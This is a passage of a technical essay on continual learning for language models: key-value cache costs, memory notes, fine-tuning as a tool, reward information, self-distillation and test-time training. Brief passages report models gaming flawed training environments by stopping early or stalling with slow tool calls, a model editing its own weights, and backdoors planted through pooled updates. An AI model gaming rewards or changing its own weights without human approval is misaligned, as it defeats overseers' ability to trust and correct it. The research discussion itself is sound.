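As a transformer reads a token, each of its layers computes a key and a value for it. Later tokens use the keys to decide which earlier tokens matter and then draw on their values. The software stores both in a key-value cache so that it needn't compute them again. For each token, the cache takes up

2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number.

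The 2 is for the key and the value, the heads are parallel sets of keys and values, and the head dimension is how many numbers each key or value contains. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba on which Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA, has 36 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128, and normally uses 2 bytes per number. Its keys and values therefore take 2 × 36 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 147,456 bytes per token, compared with about 4 bytes for the token's text on disk.

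A context of 100,000 tokens therefore needs 14.7 gigabytes, nearly as much as the model's weights, which take about 16.4. A million tokens would need 147 gigabytes, nine times as much as the weights, though Alibaba supports this model only up to about 131,000 tokens. All users can share one copy of the weights, but each different context needs its own cache.

The chip must also read the entire cache to write each new token. A commenter under the essay estimated that reading 85 gigabytes a million times costs $10 on an Nvidia GB300 chip, at about $3.40 an hour. At that rate, writing a million tokens with a full million-token context would cost about $17 in cache reading alone, compared with $1.70 at 100,000 tokens. Amodei told Patel that longer contexts are an engineering problem and need no new research. For Qwen3-8B, serving one user with a context of 100 million words would take close to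 20 terabytes, roughly the memory of a 72-chip rack. Models with more compact caches would need less, but nobody will soon provide that much context for every invoice assistant.

This is why the notes have to be much shorter than the experience. In the essay's example, a model has a million-token window and needs half of it for the current task. If it does ten tasks a day and keeps 1,000 tokens from each, the other half fills up in 50 days. If it keeps only 1,000 tokens a day, the space lasts well over a year. These numbers are made up to show how much room there is, and the essay describes 1,000 tokens per task as very high, since most memories can be pointers to documents on disk, which take up almost none of the window until the model opens them.

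### Where notes may fall short

The most serious doubt is about skill that nobody can put into words. One commenter argued that a model can learn the rules of chess from its context but can't learn to play like a grandmaster from the amount of material a grandmaster studies, and saw no sign that larger models would change this. The author replied that Claude can already play an invented game to some extent from written rules and examples, and that it would play better in the next session if it wrote down its mistakes and the reasons for them. Neither had measurements. Notes might well help a beginner improve a lot and then stop helping, in which case both would be right.

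The commenter granted that the cache has enough capacity to encode a skill. It already acts like a set of temporary weights, and a terabyte of such values would be more than enough. The obstacle is the lack of a way to train models to build the skill there. Notes can also include programs, which the essay counts as part of the documentation. A model that wrote itself a chess engine would play far better than its own weights allow, but this approach helps only where somebody can turn the skill into code.

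Patel's video editors are a harder case, because they develop a sense of what he and his audience like over several months. Amodei expected a future model to get this by reading past interviews, audience reactions and the edit history, and by asking the staff questions. He gave even odds of this happening within one to three years. It could work if those preferences are visible in the records, and a good deal of them are visible in an edit history.

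Another commenter argued that experts differ from novices because their knowledge has become part of how they think, and that relying too much on notes feels like being a goldfish. The author replied that people may need to internalize knowledge only because they can keep about ten things in mind and read perhaps ten words a second, while a model can keep a million tokens in context and read thousands of times faster. This reply is plausible for facts and rules, but for whole new fields it is open to the same dispute as Byrnes's sealed box.

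Notes also compete for limited space in the context. *LOCA-bench* (2026) compares ways of saving that space, such as deleting old material by rule or letting code process a tool's output so that only the result enters the context. But a note can do harm even when there is plenty of room. According to *RIZZ* (2026), a rule that helps with one family of tasks may hurt another. It keeps separate playbooks for each kind of task and makes a rule general only after it has worked in several. The firm's freight rule, for example, should stay with this firm's invoices. In the banking study, Mistral with corrections failed to solve 3 of the 13 tasks that it had solved without memory, though chance could explain a loss of that size. Old and new lessons can therefore still interfere when the weights are frozen, but the interference is in a file that somebody can read and correct.

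Finally, a note on disk helps only if the assistant looks for it. Friday's invoice looks ordinary, with no sign that this firm treats freight differently. Tablan and colleagues reminded their assistant to search before it responded to the customer, and again if the situation changed. The short memories that stay in every context can also prompt a search, with a line such as "check the freight rules for this client." Both methods work when somebody can foresee the kind of question that will matter. They work less well when the useful lesson comes from a job that looked quite different, because the assistant would have to recognize the resemblance before it could search for the lesson.

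## The case for adding weight updates to present models

Patel developed his proposal from Sutton's transition model. In his October 2025 essay, he describes animals as having an outer loop of reward that pushes another learning system to take in as much as it can from what they observe. The most literal equivalent for an LLM would be to fine-tune it on every token it sees, but researchers had told him that the naive version works badly. He suggested instead "making SFT [supervised fine-tuning] a tool call for the model". A tool call is a structured request, such as a web search, that the model writes and other software carries out. Here the request would be to train the model on certain text. Outer-loop reinforcement learning would reward the model for teaching itself well enough to solve problems that don't fit in its context window.

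He said he was "genuinely agnostic about how well techniques like this will work" and noted that he is not an AI researcher, but added that it wouldn't surprise him if they more or less replicated continual learning. He is more certain that continual learning is needed. He wrote in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026) that AIs can't do whole jobs as competently as people if they can only carry text files from one session to the next.

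### From reading to self-teaching

Patel is optimistic because in-context learning emerged in LLMs without anyone designing it. He thinks this happened because training gave models an incentive to process long sequences. He argues that if information could also pass from one context window to the next, models could learn to use it just as flexibly. The tool call also depends on fine-tuning being a good way to pass that information on.

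The claim about long sequences is roughly right, but length alone is not enough. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained small transformers on sequences of eight labelled handwritten characters followed by a ninth for the model to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a model could succeed by memorising labels in its weights. In some sequences the ninth character had already appeared three times, so the model could also find the label by looking back. The researchers then tested the models on unfamiliar characters whose labels appeared only in the context. With sequence length held constant, models did better on this test if more of their training sequences contained such repeats, and if they had trained on 1,600 characters instead of 100. *On the Emergence of Induction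 Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that longer contexts delay the appearance of induction heads, the attention circuits that find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what followed it.

Training has to reward looking back at material that recurs and that the weights don't already contain. Office work has plenty of such material, since the same supplier's invoices keep arriving and the firm's rules aren't in any public text. But the right reward isn't enough, because the mechanism also has to suit the task. Recurrent networks failed to develop in-context learning from the same data that produced it in transformers with the same number of weights. Fine-tuning might be the wrong mechanism even if the reward is right.

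The experiments also showed that the two ways of learning can compete. In most of them, models that got better at looking back got worse at remembering labels. A model did both well only when some characters were much more common than others, in about the proportions of words in English. Even then, it memorised only the common characters. These models were tiny, but the freight rule is the kind of rare item that would need extra practice to reach the weights.

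Patel next suggests that training could reward models for using information from earlier windows. This is plausible because models already pass such information on as text, and *When Memories Get Good* proposes rewarding them for doing it well. But this supports notes as much as weight updates. The case for weights needs a reason to think they can hold something notes can't, and the obvious candidate is skill that nobody can put into words. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (2026) aims to capture such skill by training an agent to prefer the final solution from a session with a human over the agent's own attempt, without anyone having to explain what was wrong with the attempt. Patel's version loses some of this advantage if the model writes all the training text itself. It could still write examples of good work without stating the rule behind them, but only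 if it can already produce good work.

As an alternative to fine-tuning on a session, *RPMem* (2026) trains a second network that reads the session and generates a LoRA adapter for the main model.

A model with a fine-tuning tool would get much less guidance in choosing its own training data than it gets in learning to read a context. During pretraining, the error on a late token passes back through the attention layers to the values that the model computed for earlier tokens. Training therefore directly adjusts how the model processes what it reads, and almost every token contributes a correction. With a fine-tuning tool, the model might write ten practice invoices on Monday, the software would train an adapter on them, and on Friday the model would either book freight correctly or not. The reward would depend on the whole sequence and wouldn't show which practice invoice helped.

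*Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that closely resembles Patel's proposal and is trained in this way. When the agent's context is full, it writes question-and-answer pairs about the session, and the software fine-tunes an adapter on them. The outer loop gives the pairs the same reward as everything else the agent did in that episode. It treats the fine-tuning step as part of the environment, so no error signal passes back through that step to the pairs.

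A model choosing its own training data also has to anticipate what gradient descent will do to its weights. Pretraining gave it no practice at this, though the textbooks and exercises it read contain examples of people teaching each other. In-context learning is therefore a good reason to try the proposal, but it is weak evidence that the proposal will work. Finding out requires experiments in which models write their own training data.

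### What the tool would have to do

Patel described the idea in one sentence and did not specify a design. A developer would first have to decide what the model submits. Ren and colleagues ask for short questions and answers that the session directly supports, without duplicates, and accept an empty list if there was nothing worth learning. The invoice assistant might submit the question "When does this firm enter freight separately?" with the answer "Whenever the supplier has not quoted a delivered price." Training on that pair could teach the assistant to recite the rule without applying it, so practice invoices might work better. The tool could also accept a pointer to the accounts manager's edits, so the model would not have to put the lesson into words.

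The choice of which weights to change depends mostly on the cost of serving the model. A chip works efficiently when it uses one set of weights for many requests at once. Patel estimates in his August essay that a model like DeepSeek V3 must generate more than 2,400 sequences at the same time to be served efficiently, and that serving one person with a fully personal set of weights might be over a hundred times less efficient. A large company, unlike a small firm, could generate enough traffic for its own version.

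Adapters largely avoid this problem because everyone shares the original weights. A LoRA adapter adds to a weight matrix *W* the product *BA* of two thin matrices, whose narrow dimension is called the rank. Ren and colleagues attach adapters only to the feed-forward layers. They derive *A* from the original weights and keep it fixed. They train only *B*, which starts at zero so that the model initially behaves as before. For Qwen3-8B, one of the models they use, *B* would contain about 16.5 million numbers at a rank of 16, or 33 megabytes at 2 bytes each. The key-value cache takes up the same amount of memory for 224 tokens of context.

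Patel doesn't say how long the change should last. An adapter used to solve a problem too large for the context window can be discarded afterward, and Ren and colleagues reset theirs after each episode. The firm needs an adapter that lasts at least from Monday to Friday. *Agentic-TTT* (2026) comes closer to this. For each query, a policy selects which update to make, if any, and the software stores the resulting adapters in a library for reuse.

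Somebody also needs to be able to undo a bad update. *WeAct* (2026) lets the model load and unload existing adapters through ordinary tool calls, and a failed call leaves the weights unchanged. The firm could likewise keep Monday's adapter and return to it if Tuesday's training went wrong. But deleting an adapter that contained fifty lessons would remove all of them. The firm could not remove a lesson that the developer had pooled into the shared model, and Patel warns that pooling could let hostile users plant backdoors.

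The model, the firm or the developer could hold the right to undo a weight update. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a November experiment in which a model edited its own weights directly, without training. It could test an edit up to 20 times before submitting or withdrawing it. In eight reported sessions with this procedure, it submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised the model's accuracy on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The researchers still want a person to approve every resulting model. Stephanie Chan, who led the handwriting experiments, gives a broader reason for caution in her keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025). Many methods for evaluating and aligning models assume a single base model that doesn't change.

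Finally, the developer has to decide what the model sees after the update. Ren and colleagues clear the context, so the model loses anything that wasn't stored in the weights. *WeAct* keeps the history and appends the result of the tool call. Keeping the history is safer for the user, but it makes the reward harder to interpret. If the manager's correction is still in the context, the assistant may book freight correctly even if the fine-tuning taught it nothing. The outer loop should therefore test the model with the correction removed and compare it with a copy that was never updated. *Agentic-TTT* similarly compares each result with the frozen base model's result on the same query.

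| Way of updating the weights | Who chooses the material | When the weights change | Who gets the changed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning as a tool | The model | When the model calls the tool | The client, if each has its own adapter |
| Fine-tuning on every observed token | Nobody, since everything goes in | Continuously | The client, or everyone if the developer pools the data |
| Automatic test-time fine-tuning | A rule set in advance | On each input or at a fixed trigger | Usually only the current task |
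| Periodic retraining | The developer | At each new release | Everyone |

In Ren and colleagues' system, the model writes the material but a full context triggers the update, so the system falls between the tool and the automatic method. Periodic retraining is the only one of the four methods that companies already use widely. It can teach a model about a new version of Excel, but it is a poor way to teach a rule that applies to only one firm.

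### Why laboratories still teach skills in advance

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, treats laboratories' spending as evidence about the future of on-the-job learning. The laboratories pay a supply chain of companies to build environments in which models rehearse using a web browser or making financial models in Excel, whereas people don't have to rehearse every program they might one day use. Patel argues that this rehearsal is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that otherwise artificial general intelligence, which he defines as a system that could completely automate 95% of knowledge work, is not imminent.

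Patel considers two replies. The first is that the AI laboratories need this training only to build an automated AI researcher, which will then work out how to learn from experience. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have worked on for most of a century. He also points out that an AI researcher doesn't need to make consultants' slides. The second reply is that teaching a skill once is more efficient than having every copy learn it separately. He accepts this for browsers and other common tools, but thinks people underrate how much of a job is specific to one company. A biologist told him that her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel argues that nobody will build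 a separate training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for its next small task.

The macrophage example is a good argument for learning on the job, but the spending on training environments is weaker evidence about when models will be able to do it. An Excel environment that pays for itself within a year is worth buying even if a model that can learn Excel on its own is two years away. Prior training may also make later learning easier, as Patel himself argued against Sutton. His tool call would need practice environments too, because the outer loop has to run many jobs in which a lesson from one session matters in another.

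Patel expected gradual progress. He thought laboratories would probably release something in 2026 that they called continual learning, but that reaching human level might take another five to ten years. He compared this with in-context learning, which developers are still improving years after GPT-3.

### A forecast for 2026

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, was more optimistic. Transformer quotes him as predicting that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026) traces the remark to the podcast No Priors, whose predictions episode, *The 2026 AI Forecast* (2025), came out on 19 December.

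By late November 2026, no major laboratory appears to have announced a widely used general assistant whose weights change as people use it. Google Research came closest with a post on 27 October about a method it calls sleep. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, the model periodically stops taking input, moves what it has recently learned into spare long-term weights, and then trains on examples it generates. People set the rules for this training. The method is still research, and there is no sign that Google has put it into a product. A start-up called Engram is trying to sell something similar to what the firm with the freight rule needs. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, Engram's founders describe building a team's knowledge into a model's weights. Cursor's edit predictor already learns from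 use, but only for one narrow task.

If "satisfying" means an assistant that updates its weights in ordinary use, Douglas's forecast will have failed unless something changes in the last weeks of the year. Someone who thinks good notes are enough could still claim that it came true. *Are we in a continual learning overhang* argues that learning in the weights may be closer than people assume, and a laboratory could have a working version that it hasn't released because it is too expensive or too hard to test. But as Patel points out in the August essay, a laboratory would gain a lot from releasing one, because customers would be reluctant to leave a model that had spent months learning their business, and the laboratory could charge more. With that much money at stake, the lack of a product is modest evidence that the methods don't yet work well enough.

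## How much a model learns from one episode

In his October 2025 essay, Patel complained that an LLM trained on outcome rewards "learns O(1) bits per episode", meaning the amount does not grow with the length of the episode, which can be tens of thousands of tokens long. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* gives the same estimate and contrasts it with supervised learning, where the amount grows with the number of tokens. The estimate is right about how much information the reward provides, but the number of bits is a poor predictor of how much the training will improve the model.

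### Where the one bit comes from

Information theory measures what an event reveals by how unlikely it was. An event with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits, so the result of a fair coin toss carries 1 bit. Suppose the invoice assistant books an invoice correctly with probability *p*. A pass carries −log₂ *p* bits and happens a fraction *p* of the time. A failure carries −log₂(1 − *p*) bits and happens the rest of the time. The average is therefore

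H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits.

| Chance of success | Bits in a pass | Bits in a failure | Average bits per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5% | 4.3 | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.001 | 0.011 |

The formula doesn't include the episode's length. An assistant that passes half the time gets 1 bit per attempt whether it writes 30 tokens or 30,000. At a 5% success rate, 19 in 20 attempts fail and provide almost no information, because failure was expected.

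Repeating the task adds only limited information. If eight attempts give eight different answers and at most one can be right, only nine patterns of reward are possible, because either all eight answers are wrong or exactly one is right. The eight rewards together therefore carry at most log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits.

The bound holds strictly only when the model reads nothing new during the episode. An assistant that reads the firm's rule in an email may repeat it in its reasoning, and training on that reasoning can store some of the rule in the weights. But the training isn't designed to do this, and it makes the model more likely to repeat the rule only if the attempt scores above average.

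### Five thousand bits of text

An episode of 30,000 tokens might include 20,000 written by the assistant and 10,000 from its environment, such as the invoice, the ledger's messages and the manager's emails. If we assume that each environment token carries 0.5 bits of surprise on average, the environment text carries 5,000 bits. That is 5,000 times the most a pass-or-fail result can carry, and more than 17,000 times what such a result carries on average at a 5% success rate.

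Most of those bits may be useless. An order number with ten random digits carries 33 bits, and memorising it won't help with the next invoice. The freight rule might carry only 3 bits, if the assistant already knew eight ways to book freight and thought them equally likely. Surprise measures how badly the model predicted something, which has little to do with whether it matters. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, a 2021 tutorial, ties an agent's efficiency to which information it seeks, how it seeks it and what it retains.

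The same caution applies to estimates for pretraining. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that GPT-4 could store about 3 bits per training token, assuming about a trillion weights and ten trillion tokens. This is a rough estimate of capacity and doesn't show how many of the stored bits are useful for a task.

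### What a reward bit is worth

The bound also doesn't limit how far the weights move. In GRPO, the update from one attempt is its relative score, a single number, multiplied by a gradient with a component for every trainable weight. The model's text determines that gradient, and the reward determines only the sign and size of the update. With a large enough step size, one attempt could move billions of weights a long way, even though the reward provided at most one bit of information.

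A small change can also be enough. Thinking Machines trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each, so the rewards carried at most 320,000 bits. The smallest ordinary LoRA adapter for this model, with about 3 million weights, learned as well as full fine-tuning. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained only 13 numbers, 208 bits in total, to steer Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 76% to 91%, while SFT reached 83%. With 120 numbers, reinforcement learning reached 95% and SFT 84%.

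These gains may look larger than they are. Another comparison in the same paper lists the untrained model at 88.2%, a baseline taken from earlier work, so part of the improvement may come from learning to answer in the expected form. Morris and colleagues also note that Qwen models' pretraining data may have included similar problems. Still, 208 bits are too few to teach a model arithmetic, so the model must already have had most of the ability, and training made it use that ability more reliably.

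One proposed explanation for the gap between supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning is that a demonstration doesn't show which of its features matter, so a model trained with SFT has to learn the wording, layout and method together. Reinforcement learning compares many attempts. If a habit appears equally often in good and bad attempts, the updates that encourage it and those that discourage it roughly cancel.

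The essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the reward bit is pure signal, while most of the bits in pretraining are noise for the task at hand. Its main evidence is that reinforcement learning works better than repeated supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a model's own successful attempts, even though SFT has a target at every token. The author calls the essay speculative and gives no measurements for this comparison.

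The result of the comparison may also have a simpler explanation. For a fresh attempt with a reward of 1, the basic reinforcement learning update is identical to the SFT update, token by token. GRPO differs because it subtracts the group's average reward, so failed attempts make the tokens they contain less likely. This fits the explanation by Morris and colleagues, but it means that SFT on successes does worse at least partly because it discards the failures, not because it has too many bits.

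Patel conceded in late 2025 that reward bits are more valuable than pretraining bits because they concern the task people want done. He objected that a model gets them only if it already succeeds fairly often. For example, a model guessing at random among 100,000 tokens would learn 16.6 bits from being told the right token, but learns an average of about 0.0002 bits from being told whether its guess was right. The essay agrees with him on this, and describes reinforcement learning as moving a model a short distance in a precise direction after pretraining has taken it most of the way.

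Both sides can therefore be right about training in bulk, but the firm with the freight rule has only one correction. The essay calls it remarkable that reinforcement learning can produce strong gains in ten steps. According to Thinking Machines, however, each step in training DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a well-known reasoning model, used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, so ten such steps would take 5,120 attempts. The value of each bit explains why this training works, but it doesn't let a model learn the freight rule from one failed invoice.

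### Training on everything the model reads

Patel had heard that fine-tuning on all the text in the episode, the obvious way to get more from it, works badly. It could fail for at least three reasons.

The first is irrelevant detail. The usual loss, −ln *p*, trains the model hardest on the tokens to which it gave the lowest probability. If those tokens are the digits of a random order number, the model can only reduce the loss by memorising them. *ReToolSQL* (2026) describes the same problem in training a model to query databases. Training it to predict the rows that a query returns would reward it for memorising one database instead of learning how to search any database.

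The transcript also contains mistakes. Monday's session has both the wrong freight entry and the corrected one, and plain fine-tuning trains the model to predict both alike. It also trains the model to predict the sentence explaining the difference, but doesn't use that explanation to favor the corrected entry.

Finally, most of the text is off-policy, meaning the model didn't generate it. The assistant never has to write the ledger's error messages or the manager's emails, but the loss on them can be large because it would have worded them differently. Training to reduce that loss changes weights that also affect the assistant's own writing.

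Developers who train agents with reinforcement learning usually avoid all this by masking. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, advises multiplying each token's loss by 1 if the model wrote it and by 0 if the environment inserted it. The model can still read the environment's text but isn't trained to predict it. Masking matters especially in reinforcement learning, where training on a failed attempt lowers the probability of every token included in the loss. Without a mask, the model would become less likely to predict the ledger's accurate rejection message because the message followed a bad entry.

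Masking also discards the 5,000 bits, and one recent experiment suggests that this harms the agent. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) compares agents fine-tuned on only the commands in recorded terminal sessions with agents fine-tuned on both the commands and the terminal's output, before reinforcement learning. On 300 unseen sessions, the agent trained only on commands predicted the terminal's output less accurately than the original model did. It also did less well than the other agent in the reinforcement learning that followed, and the researchers think its weaker prediction may be part of the reason.

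The result is consistent with the advice to mask the output during reinforcement learning, because the agent learned to predict it in a separate supervised stage, where no reward could reverse the direction of the update. Predicting the output is close to what Sutton's transition model does.

*Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) combines reinforcement learning with the prediction of environment text. For the prediction, it replaces the loss −ln *p* with 1 − *p*, whose gradient is *p* times as large, so the least likely tokens no longer dominate the training. The method also ignores tokens that the model already predicts with high confidence. The smaller gradient should protect the model from random order numbers, but a surprising token can also be the first sign of a rule the model didn't know, and the loss weakens learning from both equally. Both experiments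 spread their learning over many practice episodes, so they don't measure how much a model could learn from one.

### Learning from feedback with SDPO

Self-distillation is another way to decide which bits matter, using the model's own ability to learn in context. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) describes a version called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). SDPO gives the teacher the result of the student's own attempt, instead of the demonstration that Shenfeld and colleagues use.

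The model first attempts a task *x* and writes an answer *y*. The environment returns feedback *f*, such as an error message or a failed test. The software then gives the same model the task and the feedback together, and has it compute how likely each token of the original answer now seems. This second copy, the teacher, writes nothing new. It only rescores what the student wrote, which takes much less time than generating another answer. Training then reduces

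Σₜ KL( π(· | *x*, *y*₍<ₜ₎) ‖ π(· | *x*, *f*, *y*₍<ₜ₎) ),

where π is the model's distribution over the next token, *y*₍<ₜ₎ is the answer up to that point, and KL measures how far the first distribution is from the second. Gradients flow only through the student. Otherwise, as *DemoPSD* (2026) explains, the teacher could drift towards the student and ignore the feedback.

In one of the paper's examples, the task is to write a Python function that returns the numbers from 1 to *n*. Qwen3-8B writes a range that ends at *n* + 1, which in Python includes *n*, and the feedback is "Don't include n." The teacher's token probabilities differ from the student's only around the range's endpoint. Suppose the student gave the "+" a probability of 0.9 and the teacher gives it 0.1. The push on that token is then ln(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2, while tokens with the same probability under both get no push. GRPO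 would have given every token in the answer the same push.

This deals with much of the relevance problem. If the manager's correction mentions an order number along with the rule, both go into the teacher's context. The rule affects how the teacher would book freight, but the order number should hardly affect it, so little of the number reaches the weights. SDPO can also use more than one bit from an episode, because the feedback can be any text, though how much it uses depends on how well the model understands that text.

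Hübotter and colleagues tested this on 131 recent programming problems from LiveCodeBench, with error messages as feedback. Qwen3-8B started at 27.9%. GRPO raised it to 41.2% and SDPO to 48.8%, and SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. Plain SFT on correct answers written by the teacher reached 42.7% with twice as much generation, which is some evidence that training on the student's own text matters. In tests on science questions and tool use with no written feedback, SDPO used successful attempts to correct failed ones and averaged 70.2%, against 66.6% for GRPO. GRPO was still ahead after five hours in three of the ten comparisons, including both on biology.

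The headline result, however, comes from several attempts at each problem rather than from single episodes. The teacher receives the error message and, if another attempt at the same problem succeeded, the correct solution from that attempt. In a shorter run, SDPO reached 48.3% with both, 42.6% with only the solution and 39.9% with only the error message. Much of the advantage therefore depends on solutions from other attempts, though adding the error messages improves the result further.

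They can also help when the model never succeeds and a pass-or-fail reward therefore carries no information. Hübotter and colleagues trained a model separately on each of nine very hard problems, chosen from those that at least one method eventually solved. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of cases, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling from the unchanged model and 35.6% for putting past feedback in the context. The teacher could almost never solve these problems at the start either, but its corrections still helped the student improve. This is impressive, but thousands of attempts at one problem give a model far more to learn from than a single remark by an accounts manager.

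SDPO has two further weaknesses. It did worse than GRPO on a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, presumably because the teacher was bad at using feedback. Training also eventually breaks down if the teacher changes as fast as the student. The best score in that setup was 36.1%, compared with 48.8% for a frozen teacher and slightly more for a slowly changing one. *MulFeRL* (2026), which uses SDPO as a baseline, also updates its teacher slowly, and GPT-4o writes the feedback. Hübotter and colleagues left long tasks with many tool calls to future work, and engineers have since reported trouble with such tasks.

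### What happens in production

Trajectory, a company founded by Ronak Malde, trains models on how customers use them. In principle, self-distillation suits this work because it needs only one attempt at a task and gets feedback on every token. But Malde (2026) reports in *Scaling up Continual Learning* that training a model with 120 billion weights became unstable on episodes of 50 to 100 tool calls. Accuracy fluctuated, tool calls began to fail, and the model stopped following its usual format.

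Malde attributes this to the difference between the student's approach and the teacher's. The student follows its own plan for dozens of steps, while the teacher, which has access to the answer, would have acted differently from the start. At each step, the teacher therefore assigns more probability to words that would change course, such as "wait", "but" and "maybe". The student eventually learns to produce these words and keeps reconsidering instead of working on the task. Malde proposes measuring the disagreement at each step and weighting the training accordingly. If an episode goes badly wrong, most of the update goes to the first step. If it goes wrong and then recovers, the bad stretch counts for less.

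The hint given to the teacher can also reveal too much. In one of Malde's examples, it reveals that the last three digits of an answer are 000, and the resulting reasoning starts from 000 and works backwards. Similarly, if the feedback to the invoice assistant contains the correct cost code, the teacher will favour writing that code at once, and the student may learn to write a code without looking it up. Malde has another model rewrite such hints, so that "The user's login token has expired" becomes a suggestion to check the logs. He says this works decently well. It suits facts that the assistant can find for itself, but if the rewriting removed the freight rule, the student would not learn that rule.

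Malde says that with these changes the 120-billion-weight model did better than reinforcement learning on APEX-Agents, a benchmark whose tasks often take more than 100 tool calls. He gives no scores and has a product to sell, so this is weaker evidence than the LiveCodeBench results.

A more basic difficulty is that nobody can replay a real interaction. Raymond Feng's 2026 talk *Learning on the job: the future of post-training* gives the example of a recorded support conversation, which shows how the customer responded to what the agent said, but not how they would have responded to something else. GRPO in its normal form needs several attempts from the same starting point, so it can't use the recording. SDPO can, but without other attempts it has no successful solution to show the teacher, and in Hübotter's test that left the weakest form of feedback. Feng says that self-distillation has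 so far taught models specific new behaviours, and that it is still unclear how far it generalises.

Practice environments let a model make repeated attempts, but the model also adapts to the environment's faults. In one training run that Feng describes, about 10% of tool calls failed because of network problems, and the model's responses became steadily shorter although the reward did not favour short responses. If a single failed call ruins an attempt, an attempt with ten calls has a 35% chance of avoiding failure and one with fifty has a 0.5% chance, so stopping early improved the model's odds. In another run, the software discarded attempts that ran out of time. On a hard problem, the model could therefore avoid a score of zero by making many slow tool calls, and its output drifted towards gibberish.

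Training on real use avoids these artificial faults, but the model may change while the software collects thousands of sessions, in which case the sessions are no longer on-policy. Malde calls his company's current practice "pseudo-continual learning". The company gathers data continuously but updates the model in offline batches and then uploads the new version, so Monday's correction would help on Friday only if a batch had finished in between.

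## Fine-tuning at test time

Test-time fine-tuning changes the weights during use, so the model can learn from a correction before the next batch of training. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) defines it as any training that can set up a different learning problem for each test instance. Retraining a chatbot every hour on the latest news would not qualify, because all its users would still have the same model at any moment.

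The idea of training a model for a particular input is old. Locally weighted regression, a method from the 1970s, fits a new model for each prediction, using only the training examples closest to the input. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model with fixed weights has to be ready for every input it could receive, which limits how good it can be at any one of them. Leaving some of the training until an input arrives lets the model adapt to that input.

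### Practising on a task's own examples

The easiest case is a task that comes with solved examples. Each puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) shows a few coloured input grids with their outputs, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on each puzzle's examples, and on variants of them, before it answered.

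The variants matter because a handful of examples is not enough to train on. Suppose a puzzle has three solved grids. Hiding each answer in turn gives three practice questions, each with the other two grids as examples. Rotations and mirror images give eight versions of each question, or 24 in all, and swapping colours would give many more. The model can't solve these by remembering the original grids.

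This works well on ARC because software can make a variant without understanding the puzzle. If it rotates the question and answer together, the answer stays correct. The firm could similarly make variants of Monday's corrected invoice by changing the supplier's name, the amounts and the order of the lines. But if the software also changed "delivered price", the correct entry would change too, so somebody has to know which details the rule depends on.

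Later systems took the same approach further. AlphaProof, the DeepMind program that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, trained on each problem before solving it. According to Tandon and colleagues, a language model wrote a series of easier, related problems, and AlphaProof trained on them with reinforcement learning. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026), a controlled study of two newer ARC systems, VARC and TRM, examines how much a system should train before it sees a puzzle and how much afterwards.

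### Learning from questions without answers

Most inputs at test time come without solved examples. *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes TLM, a method that trains the model on the questions alone to reduce its perplexity on them. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 20 tokens each time.

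It is not obvious why predicting a question better should help a model answer it. Let *x* be the question and *y* the right answer. A small training step of size η on the question changes ln *P*(*y* | *x*), the log-probability of the answer, by approximately

η ∇ln *P*(*x*) · ∇ln *P*(*y* | *x*).

The product is positive if the weight changes that make the question more likely also make the answer more likely. Hu and colleagues calculated it for Llama-3.1-8B on 400 batches of 50 question-answer pairs from specialist subjects and found it was positive in 98.75% of the batches. This is good evidence for the idea in those subjects, though averaging over 50 pairs may hide many pairs for which the step would do harm.

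TLM trains a LoRA adapter, which preserved more of the model's earlier maths ability than training all the weights did. It trains only on questions with a perplexity above about 20, and gives more weight to those with higher perplexity. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B, scored by how closely the wording of its answers matched reference answers. The offline version can train on the whole set of questions, while the online version answers questions as they arrive and updates the adapter after every hundred.

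| Subject | Original model | TLM, offline | TLM, online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 0.245 | 0.321 | 0.279 |
| Agriculture | 0.083 | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Medicine | 0.127 | 0.237 | 0.134 |
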